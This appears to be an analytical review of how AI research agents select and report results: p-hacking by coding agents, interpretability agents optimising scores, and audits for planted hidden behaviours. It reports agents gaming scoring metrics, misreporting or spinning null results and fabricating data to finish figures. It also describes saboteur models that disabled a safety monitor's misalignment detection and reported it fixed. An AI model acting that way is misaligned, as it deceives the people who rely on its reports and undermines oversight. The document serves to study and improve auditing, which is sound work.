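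Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided even that kind of selection on the fast-food data. It used the same specification in 90.2 per cent of the subsets where that specification looked favourable and 90.4 per cent of those where it did not. In 97 per cent of its runs, it declined the request to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. On the full dataset, it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". So it had explored the data, but the results did not decide its final choice. Memory might have helped, since the data come from a famous study that Sonnet 5.5 named in 19 per cent of its runs. When the researchers disguised the data, it kept to its specification less often, but the rate was still about the same in both kinds of subset (78 and 77 per cent).

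Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that estimates stayed stable with other models. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running on GPT-5.5, with 20 runs per agent under each of three prompts. One prompt began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Each agent's average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 5 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. Chance could easily produce these differences. Both agents changed their methods in response to the stated belief, but not in ways that favoured it.

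Another prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's estimates again moved little. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But 18 of its 20 runs now concluded that the hypothesis was supported, compared with 2 under the neutral prompt. For Codex, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from 3 to 5.

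Claude Code rarely reached the favoured conclusion by loosening a standard it had stated. More often it cited no standard. Under the neutral prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions cited a decision rule it had written down beforehand, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 2 did. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. Claude Code did explore differently under the confirmatory prompt, with the average share of its models that used ordinary linear regression, for example, falling from 60 to 22 per cent. But the estimates were only slightly more favourable, so the bias entered mainly at the final choice. Even under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of about 53 estimates per run, which gave it plenty to argue either way.

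Direct requests do not always work, however. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested two coding agents on four published political science datasets with null or nearly null results. According to the summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary framing, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents worked systematically through specifications. They inflated their estimates more where the research design left more choices open.

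Balani and Panda ran an experiment without exploration. They gave a language model a fixed summary of invented results and asked it to interpret them under four framings, collecting 480 responses. When the summary described a well-powered study with no effect and the framing asked for the most persuasive positive case, the tone shifted in 27 of 30 responses, but none misstated the finding. A second model judged that only 5 of the 480 responses made the results look better than they were. Asking for a positive case therefore seldom produced a false positive when the model had only one set of results to describe. But when the framing demanded brutal criticism, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses.

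### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with the same prompts and question, and found the effect with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5. The original result is therefore a finding about particular models, not about agents in general.

The request also affects what agents report. GPT-6-Luna ignored its persona on the immigration data, but selected by significance on the same data when a client wanted a compelling finding. Bertran and colleagues saw a similar contrast with older models. Describing a hypothesis to the agents as plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical persona and one that openly encouraged p-hacking.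 An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected more than half of the runs from the two personas that sought confirmation, compared with 21 to 23 per cent for the others. Removing the rejected runs reduced the difference in support but did not eliminate it.

A request for "one compelling, defensible finding" may be more dangerous than an open request to p-hack, because it sounds like ordinary work. Agents have probably learned to recognise and refuse the open request. The results of Asher and colleagues fit this explanation, since their agents refused to search for significance but did so when the task was described differently.

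The persona prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues began every round with the words "Recall your perspective on this research question", told the agents to vary seven kinds of analysis choice, and made them settle on a single result. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and let the agents weigh all their estimates together. They then averaged over everything an agent had run. This average would hardly show a biased final choice, but it should have shown biased exploration, and it did not.

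The difference between the tasks may explain why Sonnet 5.5 was steady on the fast-food data but led with a significant result in 74 per cent of the invented trials. The fast-food question concerns one outcome, employment, and the prompt specified the type of comparison, so there is a sensible default. The invented trial has nine outcomes and gives no particular reason to prefer any of them. An agent that must pick one will look for a reason, and a small p-value is an obvious one. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied only whether a default existed. The persona gap in the original experiment remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity to be estimated, so fixing it does not always prevent bias.

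### Carrying the results over to neural networks

Applying these findings to interpretability and auditing agents first requires assuming that such agents also face many defensible analyses that can reach different conclusions. This seems safe, given how many choices InterpAgent and the agent that studied head 9.9 had to make. Miao and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to evaluations of AI models, where the conclusion can change with the benchmark or metric, but they did not test this.

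Another assumption is that chance leaves enough variation to select from. This one holds less generally, mainly for weak or patchy effects, because an agent can easily write new prompts for a target model. A trial has a fixed sample of people, and no one can go back and survey more restaurants in 1992. An agent that uses this freedom to check a surprising pattern is in a far better position than an economist, but one that keeps writing prompts until a pattern appears is in a worse position.

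The request must also call for a finding. In the experiments above, a request for a finding seems to have influenced current models more than any stated belief did. Interpretability tasks often include such a request. Asking an agent to "find a feature for hazardous content" presupposes that there is one, and the agent that studied head 9.9 had to finish with a hypothesis about what the head does. Audit instructions, however, can allow the answer that nothing is wrong.

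The evidence suggests that an agent's behaviour varies from task to task, so a rate such as 54 or 98 per cent would not carry over. Sonnet 5.5 behaved quite differently on two economics datasets, and the persona effect disappeared between two versions of the same model. But some selection in interpretability does not depend on how the agent tends to behave. InterpAgent, for example, is designed to favour the best-scoring explanation.

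Madras and colleagues made the closest direct measurement, finding a false discovery rate of at least 0.4 when agents relied on their own judgement. This supports the concern for target models' outward behaviour, but the measurement does not cover the models' internals or separate exploration from the final choice.

Repeating the null-data experiment on those inner parts would require components with no pattern to find. This is easy in a trial, because shuffling the treatment labels removes any effect of the treatment. But a neuron in a trained network usually responds to something, so an agent that reports a pattern may be overstating a weak one instead of inventing it. This makes a false positive harder to define than it was for the invented employment programme, and the false positive rate harder to measure.

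## Choices and selection in interpretability agents

An agent that explains part of a target model must choose a component, unless someone assigns one, and a layer to search. It writes the prompts, and for a patching experiment it also needs a counterfactual, the second prompt that supplies the replacement activation. It then picks a tool and a measure of the effect, and decides when it has enough evidence to stop.

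These options multiply quickly. Suppose an agent uses only patching to explain a single attention head. It might choose among four sets of prompts, three counterfactuals, three measures of the change in the output, two ways of averaging over prompts (mean or median) and two stopping points. That makes $4\times3\times3\times2\times2=144$ specifications. If the head had no effect and each specification were a test at the 5 per cent level, about seven of the 144 would be false positives on average. Correlation between the specifications does not change that average, but it clusters the false positives, so many searches would contain none and a few would contain dozens. If the agent could also choose among the 18 heads in the circuit that includes head 9.9, there would be 2,592 specifications.

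### Whether the choices change the answer

The 144 specifications are a problem only if they lead to different explanations. The best evidence on whether such choices change the explanation comes from software that searches for *circuits*, the sets of components that together perform a task. This software estimates how much each connection in the model matters, averages the estimates over many prompts and keeps the strongest connections. Although the software is not an agent, an agent has to choose many of the same settings.

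Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied these settings on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2. They redrew the prompts from the same dataset 100 times, paraphrased them, changed the counterfactual, switched from mean to median and swapped one estimation method for another. Nearly all of these changes led to substantially different circuits. Rough estimation was only part of the cause, since a connection's effect varied greatly from one prompt to the next even when they computed it exactly.

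Circuits that differ may still be correct. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a better method can substantially reduce the variation caused by drawing new prompts. Rephrasing, by contrast, changes the result because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports that structurally distinct circuits can implement the same computation. An agent that reports a circuit from one set of prompts may therefore be right about those prompts and wrong only in calling it the circuit for the task. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not expose that error.

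### Refinement compared with chance

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested whether InterpAgent's revisions improve on an explanation written in one pass. For each feature, a language model first wrote a baseline explanation from text that activates the feature strongly. The same model then revised it in up to four rounds, and the system ranked the candidates on its seven measures. A revised explanation ranked first for 63.5 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the baseline.

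But four of the five candidates are revisions, so if all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would win 80 per cent of the time. With Claude, a revision won for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. With Gemini, a revision won for 238 of 300, compared with an expected 240.

The chance rate is lower if the revisions resemble one another, because near-copies tend to win or lose together. If all four revisions were identical to one another, the baseline would in effect face one opponent and lose only half the time. If scores are normally distributed and the revisions' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the baseline's, a revision wins by chance about 71 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 63 per cent, almost exactly GPT-4o mini's result.

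The appendix breaks the wins down by round, as percentages of features:

| Model and layer | Baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 100 |
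| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 1,500 |

In the three runs with Claude and Gemini, the wins are spread almost evenly over the five candidates. If each round improved on the last, the fourth round should win most often. A chi-squared test comparing the counts with equal shares gives p-values of 0.88, 0.51 and 0.27.

The meaning of equal shares depends on how closely the revisions' scores agree. If all five scores vary independently, equal shares mean the revisions are no better than the baseline. If the four revisions score nearly alike, the baseline should win half the time by chance, so a baseline that wins only 17 to 21 per cent of the time must be worse than the revisions. InterpAgent's own example of a feature for informal French suggests that the revisions' scores can agree poorly.

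The baseline label for that feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but missed the French. All four revisions described informal or colloquial French in discussions of technology, with slightly different wording. One of the seven measures is Cohen's $d$, the difference in average activation between prompts that should and should not activate the feature, divided by the standard deviation. The four revisions scored 2.5, 2.2, 1.4 and −0.7 on it, and the baseline scored 0. This measure depends only on activations, so the scores would have been identical if the candidates had shared their test prompts. InterpAgent writes new prompts for each hypothesis, and most of the spread presumably comes from differences between those prompts.

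The top two revisions were also close, with average ranks of 1.92 and 2.28, and they tie exactly if a measure called fuzzing is left out. In fuzzing, a language model looks at up to five examples with one or two randomly highlighted tokens and judges whether those tokens caused the activation. The choice between the two revisions matters little, since both mention French. Revision clearly fixed a bad label here, as three of the four revisions separated the prompts far better than the baseline did.

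The win rates do not show how often that happens. They are consistent with either a real improvement or none, and two details of the design also make the chance rate less certain. It falls to 67 per cent when a run stops after two revisions, and rises when a round tries several candidates and keeps the best. A fairer control would rank the baseline against four more one-shot labels for the same feature. The revisions would still have an advantage, because the agent writes them to raise the weakest scores. A higher rank for the revisions would show that the agent can raise its scores, which is useful only if the scores track the quality of the explanation.

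### What InterpAgent's correction covers

InterpAgent corrects for multiple tests when it searches for features, but not when it explains them. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all $m$ features from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$. The procedure keeps the first $k$ features, and on average at most a fraction $q$ of them are false. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando set $q$ to 0.001, so a user should expect at most about one false feature in a thousand.

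A false entry here is a feature that does not differ between the groups of prompts. This standard is much weaker than the one a user cares about, because a feature for accented letters would also differ between French and English prompts. For five language families, the search returned 8,353 candidates. A language model then judged whether each was specific and relevant, and kept 69. The procedure's guarantee covers the full list of significant features, not a smaller set selected from it later. If one entry in a thousand is false and a judge keeps only eight, including the false one, the rate rises to one in eight. A sensible judge is more likely to remove false entries than to favour them, but the procedure cannot ensure this.

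The correction also doesn't cover the choice of layer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando looked for features related to harmful content in layers 0, 8 and 11, and after screening were left with none, one and three, respectively. The correction doesn't cover later choices either. In their safety example, they suppressed the top-ranked feature with a strength of −50 and showed that the target model no longer refused one safety-sensitive prompt. It still answered a harmless prompt and refused an unrelated illicit request. These checks are useful, but anyone who tries several strengths and prompts has run several more tests, which an earlier correction doesn't cover.

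InterpAgent may have a more basic problem that arises before the correction. It first clusters the prompts by how similar their activations are, then tests each feature for differences between groups. The formula in the main text compares groups defined by labels, such as language, which would be sound. But the appendix describes the tests as finding marker features "per cluster". If so, InterpAgent uses the same activations to define the groups and to test for differences between them.

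In an extreme case, prompts are split into a high half and a low half by a single feature whose activations are pure normal noise. The halves will then differ on that feature by a Cohen's $d$ of about 2.65, far above InterpAgent's threshold of 0.3. When thousands of features jointly determine the clusters, each has much less influence, so its effect size is inflated less. But the p-values would still be too small, and Benjamini–Hochberg does not correct for that. The clusters are also sensitive to the settings. In a trial with 17 languages, 18 combinations of settings produced between 185 and 396 clusters.

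Some of InterpAgent's discoveries are too strong for this to explain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the same search on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Human researchers had already identified four neurons in its first layer that help close quotation marks. InterpAgent's top marker for double-quoted strings was one of the four, and another was among its top markers for single-quoted strings. The layer has 4,096 neurons, so a neuron picked at random would be one of the four about once in a thousand tries.

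### Choosing by the score that is reported

Later agents still select explanations by score. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. DAFI revises its explanation for up to ten rounds and returns the version that scored best. On 100 features, its average score for describing what activates them rose from 82.1 to 91.4 per cent during refinement. *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that also tests and refines several explanations per feature, reached 78.3 per cent on the same measure. Part of DAFI's advantage may come from selecting explanations by the same scores that Liu and colleagues then use to compare the systems.

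DAFI can also change the test. If an explanation fails because the prompts do not activate the feature, the repair rules suggest narrowing the explanation and rebuilding the prompts. If it fails on output, the agent may replace the prompts used for steering. These repairs are sensible when the original test was poor, but an explanation can also pass because the new test is easier.

The search is often short, which limits the effect of selection. When Liu and colleagues moved DAFI to a different target model, it averaged only about 1.5 rounds per feature. They also had a second language model judge the results, and it agreed with 87.1 per cent of the pass decisions on output and 80.4 per cent of those on the connection between input and output. Both judges saw the same evidence, so their agreement is a check for a biased judge, not for lucky prompts. The most convincing result is that, after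 DAFI had accumulated written advice from 120 features, the share of features it had not worked on before that passed every criterion rose from 58 to 92 per cent. The number of rounds fell, so extra attempts cannot explain the gain.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as a loop in which language models both write the explanations and grade them. Agents that run repeated experiments are still in this loop, because a language model makes the final judgement. Kim and colleagues also point out that different measures can disagree about the same explanation, so the choice of measure is another fork.

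Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a study posted on the forum LessWrong, observed an agent optimising such a score. They built the agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it tools for writing test sentences, looking for counterexamples and steering the target model. They compared it with Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software, which prompts a language model to describe the pattern in a set of activating examples. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6 per cent, Delphi 83.8 per cent and human experts 67.6 per cent. The agent and Delphi each had the best score on 13 features, and the human experts had the best score on one.

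On one feature, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times trying to raise its score by 2 per cent, without running any more experiments. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of one percentage point, noise alone would be expected to raise the best of 45 equally good phrasings by about 2.2 points. In several other runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through and kept refining it until it was worse. It rarely used its steering tool, because steering results did not raise the score.

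A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. This is expected if the same score was used both to select the result and to evaluate it. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried converged toward gaming the scoring method.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features limit the scores, since many have no clean one-sentence description, but they call their evidence for this weak. The results for human-written explanations are at least as much evidence of a fault in the scoring. For one feature, a human wrote that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59 per cent on one measure, while Delphi's shorter "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better, though the humans wrote them to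 meet the pair's own criteria. If the human explanations are better, a wider search that selects by this score would find worse explanations even without noise.

### Six circuits with published answers

Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with human researchers on six published circuit analyses, including the one for the circuit that contains head 9.9. The circuits range from 8 heads that help GPT-2 Small complete acronyms to 64 heads that help a larger model track which object is in which box. The agent explained each component separately and repeated the whole analysis three times, making 6,382 tool calls in all. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the human descriptions for that circuit.

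For comparison, a one-shot system had the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, produce an explanation in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. Both systems came fairly close to the human analyses, and the agent showed no consistent advantage. Haklay and colleagues averaged over the runs instead of keeping the best, so neither system had extra chances to score well. The forum study likewise compared one final explanation from each method and found no gain. Neither result proves that InterpAgent's gains are an artefact, because the tasks and models differ and matching to a few published descriptions is a coarse test. One circuit had only two descriptions, so a blind guess would be right half the time.

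The agent's instructions also contain a fork. The agent should conclude that a component was interfering if patching it raises the probability of the right answer, and that it was helping if patching lowers that probability. If nothing changes, either the component has no influence or both prompts carry the same information, so the agent should try several more counterfactuals. This is good experimental advice, but it means the agent is told to keep testing only after a null result.

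In some disagreements, the published label may have been wrong. An earlier analysis of the model Pythia-160M called head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. The label may still fit the sentences in the original task, but it does not describe what the head usually does. Human researchers can overgeneralise from the prompts that suggested an explanation, just as the agent did when it described head 9.9 as applying only to humans.

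Claude's memory of the circuit containing head 9.9 also weakens the comparison. This is easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit during its analyses, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. For the boxes task, Claude said it did not know the published findings but still guessed a mechanism similar to the published one.

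Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the head 9.9 circuit with randomly shuffled ones to see how much the experiments mattered. Accuracy dropped substantially only when shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture. The drop shows that the agent was not relying on memory alone. Accuracy may have held up until then because the agent recovered the pattern despite the noise, or because it fell back on what it already knew. In the second case, its many experiments would have done little to test the explanation.

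Results also varied considerably between runs. On the acronym circuit, Haklay and colleagues scored the agent's groupings of heads by whether heads in the same group were interchangeable. The agent's best run scored 0.30 and its average was −0.02, while the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. A reader who saw only the best run would think the agent had outperformed the experts.

### Selective reporting by Goodfire's agents

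The experiments so far used agents with a fixed task and report format. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used agents for more open-ended research over several months, and its researchers reported in *You and Your Research Agent* that the agents were "biased toward optimism". In one write-up, an agent emphasised the 1 input in 100 that gave a positive result. If each input had been a separate test at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would have produced about five positive results.

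Another agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", which Goodfire counts as putting a positive spin on a negative result. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Coin flips would score about 0.5 on a task with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but the same score could be a real achievement when positives are very rare, so the description is misleading only in some settings.

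Other failures had little to do with selection. Agents that could not fix a bug sometimes generated synthetic data to complete a figure, and some treated 100 per cent accuracy caused by a bug as a breakthrough. These failures would be easier to find in full run logs than a biased choice among valid analyses would be. Goodfire gives examples but does not report how often they occurred, and the models it names, such as Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. It expects many of these behaviours to disappear as models improve, and uses critic agents to catch them in the meantime.

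The agents also made real finds. Goodfire gave one a model trained on DNA and asked it to "find interesting SAE features", and it picked out a ribosomal RNA feature that the company's researchers had already identified with the Arc Institute. An open request like this has no natural stopping point, and Goodfire says agents lack the experience to judge when to accept a null result and when to try a few more strategies.

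Goodfire also recommends running several agents on the same open question, because the effort is worthwhile if even one of them finds something useful. This is a good way to generate ideas, but if ten agents each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a false insight, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Goodfire treats agreement among all the agents as replication. Such agreement is stronger evidence than a single agent's report, but agents built on the same model and given the same data are likely to share some mistakes.

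## What audits by agents can and cannot establish

Auditing agents are easier to test than agents that explain features, because researchers can train a known behaviour (a *planted behaviour*) into a target model and see whether the agent finds it. Most of these tests measure how often the agent finds the planted behaviour, but few measure how often it reports behaviours the model doesn't have.

### Three agents tested on planted behaviours

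In July 2025, Anthropic described three auditing agents for different parts of an audit. One of them, the investigator, examines a single target model in depth by talking to it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. Its test came from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which three of four teams of human researchers worked out the goal that a model had learned to conceal.

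A single run of the investigator solved the same game 13 per cent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. By the any-hit formula, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs is right is $1-0.87^n$:

| Runs pooled | Chance that at least one is right |
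|---|---|
| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 94% |

Anthropic says only that it pooled "many" runs. If there were four, the outer loop picked the right answer almost every time at least one run had found it. If there were ten, at least one run found the right answer in 75 per cent of cases, and the outer loop picked it in little more than half of those. These estimates treat the runs as independent, which is reasonable because they all start from the same state and investigate the same target model.

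The 42 per cent is the rate at which the whole system ended up right. It is not inflated by chance as a best-of-many score can be, because the outer loop had to choose without knowing the answer. But most individual runs were wrong, and the figure does not separate pooled audits that ended with no answer from those that ended with a confident wrong one.

Anthropic also warns that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test. Despite measures against overfitting, prompts and tools that happened to suit this one target model were more likely to be kept during development, so the success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

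The second agent builds evaluations. A researcher names a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the agent designs and runs a test of how often a target model shows it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A test that reported the behaviour in every model could not separate them, so the result is some evidence about false positives. But it covers only behaviours that a researcher has already named, and an agent that searches for behaviours itself has many more ways to go wrong.

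Anthropic's red-teaming agent does search for itself, by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which is compatible with a true rate from 35 to 93 per cent (the exact 95 per cent interval). In the process, it produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a human had to review. Holding more conversations can only help on this measure, because false leads take up the reviewer's time but don't lower the agent's score.

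### Success if any of ten guesses is right

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 56 target models in *AuditBench*. They trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, planting it through either example conversations or invented documents that describe it, then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

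The agent in these tests runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and must then narrow its findings to ten predictions. A language model checks whether any of the ten captures the planted behaviour. Each overall success rate is calculated from 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

An agent that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best of the 12 added tools raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool has a helper model write many opening passages of plain text, which the target model continues outside its usual chat format, where it seems more likely to reveal its secret. Choosing the best of 13 settings inflates the top score slightly. The inflation would be about three percentage points if the settings were equally good and the runs independent.

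This scoring measures coverage, which is how often the planted behaviour appears somewhere on the agent's list. It does not measure how often a listed behaviour is real. If the ten predictions are distinct and only one can match, then at most 5.8 per cent of the predictions made with the best tool described the planted behaviour. Some of the rest could be real quirks of Llama that nobody planted, but the benchmark did not score them.

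Guessing can score well under such a rule. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours and picked ten at random would include the right one 71 per cent of the time, a higher rate than any tool achieved. The agent did not have the list, but it could have submitted the same ten common worries about chatbots for every model without talking to any of them. Suppose five of those worries matched behaviours in the benchmark: agreeing with users' mistakes, flattery, self-promotion, encouraging emotional attachment and inventing citations. The ten guesses would then score 5 out of 14, or 36 per cent, about the same as the default agent.

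The default agent did more than guess from a fixed list of behaviours. Guessing from a fixed list would turn up each behaviour in every run or in none, and the list would surely include deference to users, which the agent found in only 17 of 64 runs. In 60 of 64 runs, the agent found a tendency to withhold information that might harm animals, which few people would guess without examining the model. A fixed list would also score the same with every tool, so the gap between 35.5 and 58.0 per cent is better evidence against guessing than either figure alone.

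Comparisons on single models need more caution. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one model, sceptical of AI regulation, on which the autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. If the tool made no difference, the probability of a gain at least this large would be about 0.8 per cent. The benchmark contains 672 single-model comparisons of a tool with the default agent, so chance alone could produce up to about five such gains. This gain is probably real, because the tool surfaced features concerning AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about the right subject.

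One of the tools gave the agent the results of an earlier automated search with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source system in which an auditor model acts out a scenario with the target model and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor works from a short brief called a *seed instruction*. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 seeds three times on each target model, producing about 318 transcripts, and kept the 50 that the judge rated highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour.

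Agents with access to these 50 transcripts succeeded in 30.9 per cent of runs, slightly less often than agents without them. Those that read the summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as the default agent. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. The transcripts helped agents find deference to users, which they identified in 41 of 64 runs, but success on the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. The standard seeds mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so the highest-scoring transcripts probably show whatever looks most like sabotage, even when the model's real quirk is something else.

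A tool that steers the target model's activations towards honesty lowered success more, to 22.3 per cent. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and agents pursued these confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to distinguish signal from noise.

### How many reported behaviours are real

AuditBench contains one check for behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for anything odd apart from the planted behaviour. They could reproduce only one of the oddities it flagged, in which the target model continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. The others recurred less than 1 per cent of the time in about 17,000 repeat samples, and the team suspects they were rare accidents of sampling.

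The scan was still worth running. The invented messages appeared in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts because of a bug in the training data that the researchers had missed. They fixed the bug, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments.

Madras and colleagues also measured the false discovery rate of an agent based on AuditBench's investigator, which keeps a research log and adapts its questions as it goes. They retested each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries and estimated that 27 per cent of this agent's reports were false on text tasks and 53 per cent on image tasks. With their statistical correction, the rates fell to 2 and 10 per cent.

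The estimated rate also seemed to depend on the model behind the agent. On the task about recipe lengths in French and English, it was 19 per cent with a Gemini model, 31 per cent with a GPT model and 45 per cent with a Claude model. All these patterns were harmless, and many were presumably faint. A planted tendency to sabotage may be easier to tell from noise, so the rates may not apply to safety audits.

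### Three saboteurs and two benign models

The best available test of audits that give a verdict on a whole model includes models with nothing to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, and included two other models with no sabotage training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's misalignment detection and reported that the service was fixed. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their actions from an audit.

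Anthropic's in-house version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who plays the same role in the company's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. His confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97 per cent for each actual saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

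On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries and average scores for the other two did not stand out from those of the benign models. The judge had almost always scored individual acts of sabotage correctly, but these had little effect on averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed erratic misbehaviour with no clear pattern. Bowman found the incriminating transcripts by reading those with the highest scores. Selecting the most extreme results was the right method here, because a model's written statement that it intends to sabotage Anthropic is just as incriminating if 2,000 other conversations are unremarkable.

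Two benign models are too few to show how often this procedure would accuse an innocent one. If the false positive rate is $f$, the procedure clears two benign models with probability $(1-f)^2$. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-f)^2=0.05,\qquad f=1-\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.78.$$

Zero errors on two benign models is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 78 per cent. By the same reasoning, catching three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent. Anthropic would need to clear 59 benign models in a row to lower the bound on the false positive rate to 5 per cent.

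The calculation treats each verdict as a yes or no. The gap between Bowman's levels of confidence is some reason to expect better than the worst case, but whether a benign model is flagged also depends on the auditor's threshold. Both benign models raised some suspicion, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. In a real audit, the auditor would have followed up on these red flags, and a developer with a threshold much lower than 50 per cent might have flagged both models, which would have been false alarms.

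An audit's result also depends on which model the auditor uses for comparison. All five models, including the benign ones, scored significantly worse than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then on sale. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot if the benign models had been as well behaved as that version. But an auditor who used the commercial model as the standard would have found all five alarming.

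### One alarming transcript among 10,000

Suppose an auditing agent holds 10,000 conversations with a target model, and in one of them the model deletes its own monitoring logs and lies about it. How much the other 9,999 conversations matter depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

One genuine instance is enough to show that a model can produce a behaviour, however long the agent searched for it. But the judge may have misread the transcript. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce about ten false flags in a search of 10,000 conversations, so someone has to read the flagged conversations.

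Checks on judges are often too small to reveal an error rate like that. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator who could not see the judges' verdicts reviewed ten audits for each of three judges. The researchers intended this to expose badly calibrated judges, not to estimate their error rates precisely. Even ten agreements out of ten would be compatible with a disagreement rate of 26 per cent. Only three of each judge's ten audits were clear negatives, the kind of case that makes up most of a search through 10,000 conversations.

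The auditor may also be largely responsible for the behaviour it finds. Anthropic reports that early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes pressured a target model into behaviour that is only of interest when it arises naturally. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, or write the beginning of the target model's reply.

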